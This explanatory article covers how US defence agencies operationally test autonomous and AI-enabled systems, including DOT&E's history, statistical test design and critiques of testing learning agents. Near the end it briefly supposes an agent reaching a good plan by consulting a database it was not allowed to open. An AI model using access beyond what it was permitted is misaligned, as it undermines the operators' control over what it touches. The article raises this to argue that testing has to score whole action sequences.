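# Operational testing of autonomous AI systems: one large final test or many small ones

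## What an operational test is, and what autonomy changes

An operational test is a field test of whether a system works for the people who will use it, in the conditions where they will use it. Armed forces test aircraft, vehicles, radios and software this way before buying them in quantity. The United States usually runs one large test near the end of a programme. A government agency independent of the developer tests equipment close to its final form, and the result informs the decision whether to start full production.

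Autonomous systems, which choose their own actions within a task, fit this pattern less easily, as do systems that contain models trained on data. Their developers may retrain and replace the software many times, and their behaviour can depend on the surroundings in ways nobody foresaw. Testers disagree about whether to keep the large final test, spread the testing over many small trials during development, or rely on something other than testing before use.

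### The definition in US law

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions" of a weapon, a munition, a piece of equipment or a key component of one, together with the evaluation of the results. The purpose is to find out whether the item is effective and suitable for combat use "by typical military users". The definition therefore excludes laboratory trials and demonstrations by the manufacturer's own engineers.

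Under Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, which governs the production of major weapons, an assessment based only on computer models, simulation or the study of design documents does not count as the test that the section requires. Testers may still use simulation alongside field trials. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, a simulator let testers test the F-35 fighter against denser threats than they could arrange in open air, and the test would not have been adequate without it.

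The definition doesn't set the size, date or number of tests, so a platoon's two-day trial and a campaign lasting several years can both be operational testing. The single large test comes from the production rule in section 4171.

*DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the Department of Defense's general policy on operational testing, defines effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Effectiveness depends on how the unit performs, so a sensor that detects everything but swamps its operator with alerts may score poorly. Suitability concerns whether the unit can keep the system going in the field, and it includes reliability, maintenance, transport, safety, staffing and training, among other things. A system can be effective yet unsuitable, for instance if it performs well but needs a specialist mechanic after every outing.

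### A scout drone as an example

As an invented example, a platoon sends out a small scout drone to look for vehicles. Each trial is one search of one area. A trial succeeds only if the drone finds the vehicles there and reports them correctly, with no partial credit. The required success rate is 80%.

That figure refers to the drone's underlying success rate, *p*, over the searches it will perform in actual use. Testers can't observe *p* directly, so they estimate it as *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of successes in *n* trials. If the drone succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, the estimate is 80%, though a somewhat better or worse drone could easily produce the same count.

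The requirement also assumes a particular mix of conditions. Suppose the drone succeeds in 95% of searches over farmland and 50% of searches over forest. If users divide their searches evenly between the two, *p* is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50, or 72.5%, and the drone does not meet the requirement. If four searches in five are over farmland, *p* is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 86%, and the same drone does.

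The example deliberately covers only effectiveness at one task. It leaves out suitability and anything an enemy might do to the drone.

### Developmental, operational and live-fire tests

The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of test:

- Contractors and the government both run developmental tests, to get feedback on a design. For the drone, engineers might measure how long the battery lasts, or whether the camera can pick out a car-sized object from the specified height.
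- The government runs operational tests, to learn whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Soldiers would take the drone out and search with it.
- The government also runs live-fire tests, which examine survivability and lethality: what happens when an enemy attacks the system, and what the system does to its targets. Testers might shoot at the drone or jam its radio link.

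A system can pass one kind of test and fail another. The drone's camera might meet its specification while soldiers using it in wind and dust miss half the vehicles.

Air Force aircraft programmes have traditionally run developmental and operational tests as separate phases, according to the US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) ("DAF" is the Department of the Air Force). An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to the developmental phase. An aircraft that passes both is cleared for use.

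Current policy allows some overlap between developmental and operational testing. The Department of Defense encourages "integrated" testing, in which operational testers collect data for their own purposes during developmental events. They must first set criteria for which data are good enough to use. The final operational test then has to answer any questions that remain from the earlier events.

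### Who runs the tests and who oversees them

Each military department has its own operational test agency: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, and the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center (AFOTEC). Each agency reports to the head of its service, which keeps it outside the chain of command of the programme office buying the system.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, an abbreviation also used for the office) oversees them. The Director is a civilian whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Under section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Director is independent of the officials responsible for acquisition and may report views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it. The Under Secretary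 of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees that testing.

Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code, operational testing of a major programme cannot start until the Director has approved the plan in writing, including the funding for it. Afterwards the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. Congress and the Secretary receive the report in exactly the same form. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would also have in combat, such as maintenance.

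In December 2025, Congress amended the Director's duties to include aligning operational testing with the objectives of the acquisition system, but kept the definition of such testing, according to PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, an online copy of section 139. The office also has fewer staff since the Secretary ordered cuts in May 2025. Carroll Quade, who was performing the Director's duties when DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) appeared, still described the office's mission as ensuring adequate testing and providing independent evaluation.

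### Where the final test falls

A major weapon normally goes through low-rate initial production before full-rate production. Under the U.S. Code, one purpose of this stage is to supply production-standard articles for operational testing. The final operational test, officially called "initial operational test and evaluation", comes next. The programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the test is complete, and the department may not make its final decision to do so until Congress has the Director's report.

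This can be very late in a programme's life. GAO found in June 2025 that the expected time to deliver an initial capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes. The F-35's final test took several years. The Director signed the report in early 2024, in time to inform the full-rate production decision on what DOT&E describes as a $2 trillion programme.

The statutory rule restricts production but not operational use. If the Department of Defense decides to use a system operationally before the full-production decision, the law requires only that the Director report as soon as practicable. The rule also covers only major programmes, so a cheap drone might never come under it. Departmental policy is broader, requiring a final test for every programme on the department's main acquisition route, and for software and business systems before full deployment.

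The same policy recognises four other kinds of operational test event. An early operational assessment can be based on documents and early data. In an operational assessment, trained units test a version that is not yet ready for production, and a programme may hold several such assessments. Follow-on testing comes after the final test and covers modifications, repairs, new threats and new environments. Operational demonstrations are used on a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. The policy therefore already includes small, early tests, but on the main route no number of operational assessments can replace the final test.

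The defence act of December 2025 sets up an alternative pathway that exempts some programmes from the final operational test. It covers programmes that the Secretary designates and new programmes for software and certain related hardware. For these programmes, the services must write a single strategy that combines developmental and operational testing and gathers feedback from operations early and continuously. The Director has full access to the raw data and evaluates them throughout, but cannot insist on approving test plans in advance. PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, an annotated copy of section 4171, reproduces the text of the pathway. GAO reported in March 2026 that the department planned to revise its testing policies by the end of the year, so further changes may follow.

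### Autonomous, AI-enabled and learning systems

People often use "autonomous" and "AI" as if they meant the same thing. They name different properties, as the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, or ARLIS, pointed out in its report on a January 2021 workshop, ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?* An autonomous system chooses its own actions within a task, without step-by-step human direction. An AI-enabled system, in the sense used here, has at least one component whose behaviour comes from training on data. (The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of both, has a broader definition that takes in any system using AI.)

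The scout drone could be autonomous, AI-enabled or both. If it plans its own route using rules that a programmer wrote, it is autonomous but not AI-enabled. If a soldier steers it while a trained model marks possible vehicles on the screen, it is only AI-enabled. If it picks its own route and uses a trained model to recognise vehicles, it is both.

A learning system is one whose behaviour changes through training, and when that training happens matters for testing. If the developer trains the drone's recognition model, freezes it and loads the same copy onto every drone, testers can state exactly what they tested. The precise system under test, including its software version, settings and any stored memory, is called the test article. If the developer retrains the model and releases version 2, that is a new test article, but everyone knows when the change took place. If each drone instead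 keeps adjusting its model using the data it collects in service, two drones that left the factory identical may soon differ, and neither will exactly match the one the testers flew.

ARLIS noted in its workshop report that developers had historically been expected to switch learning off before deployment, though it thought this might be changing. It added that a system that keeps evolving has no final delivery. A model with learning switched off also changes, but only when developers update it. The National Academies committee described a cycle in which developers monitor a model in use, retrain it on data from that use, and deploy it again.

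A model's performance can change even after the model is frozen. If an enemy starts hiding vehicles under a new kind of netting, the drone's success rate may fall even though its software has not changed. The Department of Defense therefore asks testers to help detect such drift after fielding. Their test plans must also state when, how and how often the models are trained, and whether any training takes place during the test itself. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature, so it would not cover a drone that had learned its search tactics through reinforcement learning.

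Autonomy changes what has to be tested, even when no part of the system learns. A soldier steering a drone can use judgement to make up for many of the machine's limitations, but a drone that steers itself has to supply that judgement, so it becomes part of what is tested. The manual calls for testing whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and respond when it does something unexpected. For the trained components, it also requires a set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those in training.

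A large final test needs a fixed test article and a sample of conditions that represents real use. Retraining changes the test article. A representative sample is harder to choose when, as the manual warns, a model depends strongly on its operating conditions in ways that are difficult to anticipate.

### Tactical tests, and four positions

A "tactical test" here means a short field test of one task, in one set of conditions, by the people who would use the system. For example, a platoon might spend two days searching a dozen areas of open farmland with the scout drone in clear weather. The term is not an official category. The closest official categories are the operational assessments that the Department of Defense also calls limited user tests or quick reaction tests.

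Four positions recur in the debate over how to test autonomous systems. Supporters of one final test want an outside agency to test the production version thoroughly before full production begins. Supporters of many small tests want users to try successive versions in varied environments throughout development. A third group would put a system into service early and do much of the testing there. A fourth would limit what the system may do and test the mechanisms that enforce those limits.

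## The case for one independent test before full production

The main argument for a large final test is that full-rate production commits a government to spending large sums and its forces to relying on the system, and both commitments are hard to undo. Supporters therefore want strong evidence first, from enough realistic trials that luck is an unlikely explanation for the outcome. They draw on statistics and on the history of weapons that went into production without such a test.

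### Why Congress created an independent office

Before 1983, the officials who bought weapons also oversaw the operational tests. *Test and Evaluation* (GAO, 1997) traced the creation of DOT&E to reports that this conflict of interest had led to inadequate tests and to new systems that performed poorly in the field.

In June 1983 GAO testified that the test data sheets the department sent to Congress still left out results, conclusions and known weaknesses. GAO had also found unrealistic conditions in tests that the services ran jointly, and it suspected that placing the test programme under the Pentagon's director of research and engineering was part of the problem. The law of September 1983 set up a separate Director and made full production depend on the Director's report.

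*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a more dramatic account. It attributes the office's creation to "horror stories" about the M16 rifle in Vietnam and to embarrassing test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The gun had done badly in earlier trials, but the test that ended the programme took place in 1985, two years after the law, so the dates fit only loosely. Both weapons are still useful cases because official reviews describe in detail what the testers did and didn't do.

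### The M16 rifle's ammunition

By 1965, US troops in Vietnam wanted more firepower, and the M16 became their basic rifle before the Army had tested it thoroughly. Complaints about jamming followed. The Department of the Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) counted about 250 tests of the rifle. Only two took place in the tropics, the only region where the Army had used it in combat.

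The panel's clearest example of a missed problem involved the cartridge powder. Early demonstrations used a DuPont propellant, IMR 4475. When DuPont said it could not meet the specification's limits on pressure and velocity, the Army looked for alternatives. In March and April 1964 its testers fired cartridges with several candidate powders, including a "ball" powder from Olin Mathieson. They did not measure the rifle's rate of fire. The Army approved the ball powder that June.

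The new powder drove the rifle's mechanism harder and made it fire faster. The design limit was 850 rounds a minute, but later tests recorded rates close to 960, and malfunctions became more common. Colt, the manufacturer, designed a new buffer, the part that cushions the recoil. The new buffer entered production in December 1966, and the Army began its most thorough test of it nine months later. Time magazine reported that the Defense Department had ordered changes to all the services' M16s, including about 135,000 in Vietnam.

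The powder was only part of the problem. The jam that soldiers found hardest to clear, a failure to extract the cartridge case from the chamber, became rarer with ball powder, presumably because of the extra energy. Pitted chambers were another cause, and an inspection found about 65% of the Marine Corps' rifles unserviceable because of them. A longer trial in a wet climate might have exposed the pitting too.

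The Army panel also criticised the 250 tests as a whole. Their aims and methods varied widely, some results conflicted, and project managers could order a test and receive the results without their superiors knowing. Supporters of one large test can fairly cite this history, because the 250 tests never established whether infantrymen could rely on the rifle, with its actual ammunition, in the jungle.

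### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York had twin radar-directed guns on a tank chassis and was meant to protect troops near the front from helicopters and other aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion, and it wanted them quickly.

As GAO recounted in *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army tried to save time by using components from existing weapons and postponing much of the testing until after production began. It chose the winning design in 1980 after one short combined test of two prototypes. The contract's fixed-price options had set deadlines, regardless of what the gun had demonstrated by then, so officials who wanted to wait for better evidence risked losing a good price. In one test that began in 1982, the Army tried three times to show that the prototype was ready for production, then gave up because the prototype was unfit for testing. The Army still ordered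 146 guns in fiscal years 1982 and 1983.

The first attempt at a realistic battlefield test of the gun took place between April and June 1985, in the fourth year of production. A developmental test had just shown that the gun met or exceeded 141 of the 163 contract specifications tested. In the operational test, helicopters hovered beyond the gun's range and fired on the troops it was defending. The Army required the gun to be ready for use 90% of the time, but the measured figure was at most 64%, and the Army's test agency estimated 33% after counting delays for spare parts and administration. The manufacturer's warranty didn't help because it covered the specifications, not performance in the field.

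Evaluators disagreed about what the data meant. The test consisted of 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. To pass, the Sergeant York had to reduce losses among the defended troops by 27 to 36% compared with an older gun, the Vulcan. The Army's experimentation centre worried that 51 trials were too few, so it gave more weight to the 1,200 or so occasions on which the gun could have engaged an aircraft. It concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency excluded some trials in which it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had met the standard. The Army's official assessment was more favourable still. DOT&E examined the same data and called the gun ineffective, unsuitable for combat and only marginally better than what the Army already had. (The Department of Defense later told GAO that the Army's final assessment had used additional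 and more valid results.)

Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger accepted DOT&E's conclusion and cancelled the programme in August 1985, after 64 guns had been delivered. He suggested that the weapon may have been flawed from the start, because its cannons lacked the range to hit helicopters armed with modern missiles (Los Angeles Times, 1985). He estimated that the cancellation would save $3 billion (*DIVAD gun gets the axe*, Christian Science Monitor, 1985).

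This is good evidence for testing under realistic conditions with an outside evaluator. It is weaker evidence for waiting until the end, since a modest trial against hovering helicopters in 1981 might have revealed the range problem at far lower cost. GAO recommended enough realistic testing to expose major shortcomings before even initial production. It also compared the gun with a rocket launcher that the Army had bought on a similarly fast schedule. The launcher's schedule left time for an operational test of production units before full-scale production, and it entered service in about six years. The launcher was also a simpler weapon, so the extra test can't be the only reason it succeeded.

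### What the new office changed

DOT&E's early record was mixed. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988), a review of six weapons, found that the office's oversight was methodologically inadequate and had little effect on major production decisions.

By 1997 testing had improved. GAO studied 13 weapons and concluded that DOT&E's involvement had made realistic and thorough testing more likely. For example, the Army had made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin anti-tank missile since its initial operational test and evaluation in 1993. The Army thought technical tests were enough to clear the changed missile for full production, but DOT&E insisted on another operational test first, which gave more confidence that the changes had done no harm.

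DOT&E also required soldiers to carry Javelins a realistic distance before firing them. Missiles carried this way failed to leave the launch tube, and the Army traced the fault to a badly designed wiring harness, which it redesigned. An engineer who took a missile straight from its crate to a firing stand would probably never see that failure.

Test agencies also told GAO that DOT&E's demands were unnecessary, or unrealistic given the agencies' resources. DOT&E could only report, and had no power to stop the department from producing a weapon that had done badly.

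### Designing the test

A platoon could watch the scout drone from the previous section find two vehicles in a realistic test, with real mud and real soldiers, and still know very little about its success rate. To learn more, testers need to decide in advance which conditions to cover, how many trials to run and how to judge the result. Statisticians call the first part of this work design of experiments. DOT&E taught it to its staff in a 2012 course, and DoD Instruction 5000.98 lists it among the methods testers should use.

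Testers begin with the factors likely to affect performance. For the drone, these might be the terrain (farmland, forest or town), the light (day or night) and the vehicles' concealment (in the open or under netting). These give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, so testing each one five times would take 60 searches.

Because the factors are crossed, the same 60 searches compare 30 by day with 30 by night, and also 30 with netting and 30 without. They can also reveal combined effects, such as netting that defeats the drone only in the dark. A tester who started from clear daylight over farmland and changed one factor at a time would miss that. Testers should also run the searches in random order. If they left the forest until last, they might blame the forest for poor results caused by crew fatigue.

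The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Four more with two settings each would turn 12 combinations into 192. Testers can run a carefully chosen fraction of them, but then they have to assume that some combined effects are too small to matter.

Next, testers freeze the drone's configuration so that all 60 searches test the same version. If the developer installed an update after search 30, the testers would have 30 results for each of two versions instead of 60 for one.

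They also choose the measure and the pass mark before they see any results. The DoD's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) requires test plans to state measures and evaluation criteria, and to link them to production or fielding decisions. This matters because the choice of measure can change the verdict. The Sergeant York's evaluators disagreed partly because they counted different things.

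### The pass mark and the number of trials

A pass mark of 48 successes in 60 searches would be too lenient, even though it matches the drone's required success rate of 80%. A drone with a true success rate of only 75% would reach 48 by luck about 23% of the time. Raising the mark to 54 would make such a lucky pass less likely.

If the searches are independent and the drone has the same chance *p* of success in each, its chance of passing is

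P(pass) = Σ C(60, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 54 to *k* = 60.

Here C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 60 searches succeed. A drone with a true success rate of 80% passes about 3% of the time. Any worse drone passes less often, so a drone that falls short of the requirement has at most about a 3% chance of passing.

In exchange, the test carries a substantial risk of the opposite mistake, failing a drone that is good enough. A drone with a true rate of 90%, well above the requirement, passes only about 61% of the time, so the test wrongly fails it about 39% of the time. At a true rate of 85%, the chance of passing is just 18%. A test's "power" is its chance of passing a drone that is good enough, and it depends on how good statisticians assume the drone to be.

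Moving the pass mark only exchanges one risk for the other. To reduce both, the testers need more searches, as these calculations for four possible tests show:

| Searches | Pass mark | Chance that an 80% drone passes | Chance that a 90% drone passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 21% | 68% |
| 20 | 19 | 7% | 39% |
| 60 | 54 | 3% | 61% |
| 120 | 104 | 4% | 91% |

With 20 searches, testers can choose a lenient pass mark that passes one in five borderline drones, or a strict one that fails most good drones. With 120 searches and a pass mark of 104, both risks are below 10%.

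A tactical test of a dozen searches is still less informative. Even if testers demanded a perfect score, a drone that succeeds in 80% of searches would pass about 7% of the time, and one that succeeds in 90% would pass only 28% of the time. The statistical argument for concentrating the effort is that spreading 60 searches evenly over five versions of the drone gives each version only 12, which is too few for a convincing test unless testers can justify combining the results.

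A good overall result can hide a weakness in particular conditions. The pass mark of 54 allows six failures, so the drone could fail all five night searches for netted vehicles in forest, fail once elsewhere, and still pass. Testers should look at the results for each combination of conditions as well as the total, but five searches can reveal only a severe weakness. Estimating the success rate in every combination as precisely as the overall rate would take roughly 12 times as many searches.

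### What the theory assumes

These calculations tell a buyer something about drones in service only under certain assumptions:

- The drones in service behave like the test article. A factory can usually ensure this for a gun barrel by controlling materials and dimensions. After a significant design change, as with the Javelin, the buyer needs a reason to think that the old result still applies.

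- Testers can list the conditions that matter, set limits on them and sample within those limits. They also need a rough idea of how often each condition occurs, since the mix affects the overall success rate. If they spread their searches evenly over the 12 combinations, they can reweight the results to match the expected mix, but only for conditions that they included.

- Performance between the tested points resembles performance at those points. If the drone finds vehicles from 50 metres and from 150 metres, the testers infer that it will also find them from 100. For a gun's range or an engine's power, physics often justifies this kind of interpolation.

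- The trials are independent. Suppose the testers fly the 60 searches as six outings of ten, and one foggy morning spoils a whole outing. If searches come in groups of *m* with a correlation *r* between results in the same group, *n* searches are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.2, the 60 searches are worth about 21. The 1,200 engagement opportunities in the Sergeant York test came from only 51 trials, so they were probably worth far fewer than 1,200 separate results.

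- The users in the test resemble the users in service. When the Air Force tested a radar upgrade for its AWACS surveillance aircraft, DOT&E insisted on a cross-section of typical crew members. According to GAO, this kept out personnel who had flown in the engineering and developmental tests.

Independence applies to the equipment as well as the trials. The Army panel pointed out that a rifle test needs both enough rifles and enough rounds through each. One major series of M16 tests used two rifles for several trials in harsh conditions. One of them repeatedly failed to eject cartridge cases, but the testers still used it in four of the nine trials. They would have learned little about the rest of the production run by firing thousands more rounds through the same two rifles. Similarly, the results of 60 scout drone searches with one airframe could reflect a quirk of that airframe.

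None of these assumptions needs to hold perfectly. Testers can add drones, spread searches over more days or widen the range of conditions, and then state the remaining uncertainty. The National Academies committee, which favours continuous testing for AI, accepted that the traditional sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapon systems over 70 years. But the committee argued that the sequence was not designed for AI and fails when applied to it.

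### The practical objection to continuous testing

Even a tester who accepts that AI software will keep changing may doubt that operational testing can keep up. David Beyrodt, a test design director, took this view in *Test Design Policies and Practices*, a short set of slides dated August 2023. Beyrodt wrote that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable", and proposed initial operational test and evaluation of the capability the programme is delivering, then follow-on operational testing that includes regression tests of the AI. These tests repeat earlier trials after a change to check that what worked before still works.

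The slides do not name Beyrodt's organisation, but one heading, "AI and MBTD", suggests the US Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR). OPTEVFOR's *Test Planning Handbook* (2024) uses "MBTD" for Mission-Based Test Design, its method of planning tests. Beyrodt therefore likely had a Navy connection, but may not have been stating Navy policy.

Beyrodt also gave no reasons for the claim, but the drone example suggests one. If the developer releases a new version every month and each version needs its own 60 searches, the testers must fly 720 searches a year for one task and one type of drone. They also need soldiers, vehicles, land and somebody to play the enemy. Each trial of a warship's combat system might need a crew at sea and several aircraft. When GAO interviewed test agencies in the 1990s, the agencies already thought that DOT&E asked for more than they could supply, and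 most of the weapons under discussion then did not change every month.

Beyrodt ruled out only continuous *operational* testing. Beyrodt wanted operational testers to get involved earlier with AI, before a programme's first formal milestone. The slides also call for simulation to find the limits within which a system works, careful control of software versions, and a tailored approach to each system. A programme could follow this advice and still run frequent laboratory tests.

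Regression tests are cheaper than a full repeat, but they have the same problem with sample size. Suppose the drone succeeded in 90% of searches before an update, and the testers fly 20 searches afterwards. They investigate if it succeeds in 15 or fewer, a rule that raises a false alarm about 4% of the time. They will notice a drop in the true rate to 60% about 95% of the time, but a drop to 80% only about 37% of the time. Successive updates could therefore each lower the rate modestly without the testers noticing.

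## The case that the standard theory does not fit systems that learn

Beyrodt's objection to continuous testing was practical. Critics of the standard theory raise a more basic problem. They accept that a large, careful test produces sound data, but if a system learns, remembers or works out its own route to a goal, they doubt that testers can infer much from those data about the system soldiers will eventually use.

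Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in detail in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They screened 26 public documents, mainly on US, British and NATO practice, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then worked out what each practice assumes about the system under test.

Their subject is "agentic" AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. Most are built around a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched one such project, Agent Network, to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

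### The link between evidence and claim

An assurance case is a written argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. For the scout drone, the claim might be that it will succeed in at least 80% of searches in service, and the evidence is that it succeeded in 54 of 60 test searches. The argument is that those results apply to later searches because, for example, the drones in service match the test article and the test terrain resembles the terrain where they will be used.

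Richard and colleagues conclude that for agentic systems this argument is the weak link. The claim can be clear and the evidence accurate, and a programme can meet every procedural requirement, yet nobody may have good grounds for moving from one to the other. They identify eight assumptions on which the argument usually depends, in four groups:

| Group | What testers assume | What weakens the assumption |
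|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | The system composes new actions as it works |
| | They can specify the inputs in advance | The system chooses which sources to consult |
| | The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | New tools and agents can join after deployment |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Early differences carry through to later steps |
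| | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| | The objective stays the same throughout | The system revises its own priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the components are a guide to the whole | The components' interactions take shape only in operation |
| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | The system adapts, delegates and acts quickly |

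The researchers inferred these weaknesses from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, without running experiments. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps. They left out ordinary machine learning, such as a model that only recognises vehicles in pictures. The Pentagon's own guidance and the National Academies' Air Force study are better guides for such models.

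### Small changes in input can have large effects

In the earlier example, testers fly the scout drone at 50 and 150 metres and infer how it performs in between. Suppose it finds 95% of vehicles from 50 metres and 85% from 150, and engineers know from the optics that the rate can't change by more than 0.2 percentage points per metre. At 125 metres, the rate must then be at least 95 − 0.2 × 75, or 80%. Working down from 150 metres gives the same minimum, and the minimum is higher at every other height in the range. Two test points therefore guarantee a rate of at least 80% throughout.

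The guarantee depends on the limit on how fast the rate can change. Without that limit, the same two results could come from a drone that finds nothing from 110 metres.

Many learned models have no known limit of this kind, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A small change in input can cause a sudden, large change in output. The drone might recognise a lorry in one video frame and miss it in the next because a branch has moved. Standard experimental designs assume that output varies continuously between test points, so they tend to make such models look more predictable than they are.

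The performance of a physical system can also change abruptly, as an aircraft's can near the speed of sound, but testers know from physics where to expect the change. The department warns that for most learned models, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. Failures may be scattered through the operating range instead of clustering at its edges. They can also be hard to reproduce. If testers repeat the lorry search, the light and camera angle will differ slightly, and the drone may find the lorry this time.

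This objection doesn't apply to averages estimated from random samples. If testers draw 60 searches at random from the conditions of actual use, they get a fair estimate of the average success rate, however erratic the model, because the estimate involves no interpolation. The department accepts that traditional experimental design may be adequate for average performance, but it wants testers to look for the worst cases separately.

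Random trials are inefficient at finding those cases. Suppose the drone always fails in some unforeseen 1% of conditions. The chance that 60 random searches would all miss those conditions is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. Testers would need 299 searches for a 95% chance of encountering a failure at least once. An enemy who discovered this weakness could make those conditions far more common. The department therefore recommends adversarial testing, in which testers hunt for failures and use each result to choose the next trial.

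Even the estimate of average performance is only as good as the sample of conditions tested. The National Academies committee considered it certain that deployed models would meet conditions absent from their training data and sometimes behave in unanticipated ways. Testers have to measure how far performance falls in a new environment.

### The test article changes

When the Army redesigned the Javelin's wiring harness, engineers could say which part had changed. The effects of retraining a model are harder to isolate, because a computer-vision model may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, most of which have no straightforward meaning of their own. If the developer retrains the drone's model on pictures of netted vehicles, it may also respond differently to haystacks.

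The National Academies committee heard that a fielded model's performance could change significantly with every update. New data usually help, but data that contain errors or that an enemy has tampered with can make a model much worse. Testers can still reuse some evidence from one version when they evaluate the next.

A test can change a system that learns during use. *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, written by Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs for the British defence company QinetiQ, made this point in 2019. Suppose the scout drone learns after every search. It succeeds in 10 of its first 20 searches, 16 of the next 20 and 19 of the last 20. The total is 45 out of 60, or 75%, which is well above the drone's success rate at the start of the test and well below its rate at the end. If the testers had flown the searches in a different order, the drone might have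 learned something different.

Testers can avoid this by saving a copy of the drone's software and restoring it before each search. They then have a valid result for that copy, but not for the software after a month of learning in service.

Stored memory can have a similar effect even when nobody retrains the model. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical scenario, "Nothing to declare", in which an agentic system maintains a shared picture of the ships, submarines and aircraft around a naval task group. The system combines radar, acoustic and allied reports, and it keeps its memory when the officers on watch change so that the incoming officer has an up-to-date picture.

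The system stores its own inferences alongside the observations and does not mark which is which. Suppose it classifies a faint contact as a fishing boat during the night. In the morning, the new officer sees a fishing boat on the screen, with no sign that this was a guess, and the system uses the same guess to select which sensors to check next. After several weeks, its behaviour depends on a store of inferences that did not exist when testers examined the system.

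Nobody has installed new software, so the version number is the same and the rules don't require another test. The navy could preserve the tested configuration by freezing the memory, but then the system could no longer pass an up-to-date picture from watch to watch, which was the reason for having it.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page, describes fixed configurations for testing as "a thing of the past". That is too general, because a developer can still freeze a recognition model for months. The claim is more plausible for agents with memory, because the version number no longer identifies the system being tested.

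### There may be no agreed right answer

Testers can score the scout drone because a vehicle is either there or it isn't. Software engineers call a standard for telling correct behaviour from incorrect a "test oracle". Many tasks that armed forces might give to an AI agent have no convenient oracle.

Two headquarters could give a campaign-planning system the same information and receive different plans, both of them sound. Testers who treated only one plan as correct would penalise good work, but if they accepted any plan that looked reasonable, they might pass one based on a misunderstanding.

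Changes of priority are especially hard to score. A system may move a supply route down its list because new intelligence shows that the route matters less, or because it has misread what the commander wants. The revised list looks the same in both cases, so testers have to examine how the system arrived at it. Richard and colleagues, who make this point, found no established criterion for telling a sensible adaptation from a drifting objective.

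Scoring only the final result can also hide dangerous steps. An agent might produce a good plan after consulting a database it was not allowed to open. A test therefore has to score the whole sequence of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with the length of the task.

The National Academies committee found a related problem in Air Force practice. Traditional programmes test against performance figures that officials set during design. The committee called knowing which requirements to test AI against a "fundamental and persistent challenge", first for a model alone and then for the aircraft or command system containing it. It also worried that officials might discard a system for missing some narrow requirement even though it performed better than expected in tests.

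This difficulty is older than systems that learn. The Sergeant York's evaluators disagreed about how to measure an anti-aircraft gun, and military planners have long argued over plans. With a system that learns, evaluators also have to decide whether it understood its orders, a question that did not arise with the gun.

### Components that pass alone can fail together

Suppose the drone's recognition model and route planner each pass their own tests. The model's confidence correctly drops when trees obscure its view, and the planner saves battery power by favouring areas where the model gives clear results. Together, they make the drone avoid forests, where the enemy is most likely to hide, even though neither component has malfunctioned.

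Engineers run integration tests because components can interact badly. Conventional components usually exchange data in a format set by a written specification, so testers can check each component against the specification. But AI agents often pass each other summaries in ordinary language, so an agent may receive input unlike anything testers have tried.

In another scenario, "Three cooks, one broth", Richard and colleagues imagine a planning system that divides its work among three subordinate agents, one each for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. The agent in charge, the "orchestrator", combines their answers into courses of action for the commander.

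The supplies can reach their destinations, the strikes are sound, and the intelligence plan covers the right targets. But the three agents have assumed different timetables and different positions for friendly forces. The supply plan might have a unit waiting at a depot on the morning when the strike plan needs it 50 kilometres away. No test of a single agent could reveal this fault, because it arises only when the orchestrator combines the plans.

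In a human headquarters, staff officers normally discuss their drafts and might notice the conflict. The orchestrator has replaced those conversations, so the new system has lost a check that nobody had written down as a requirement.

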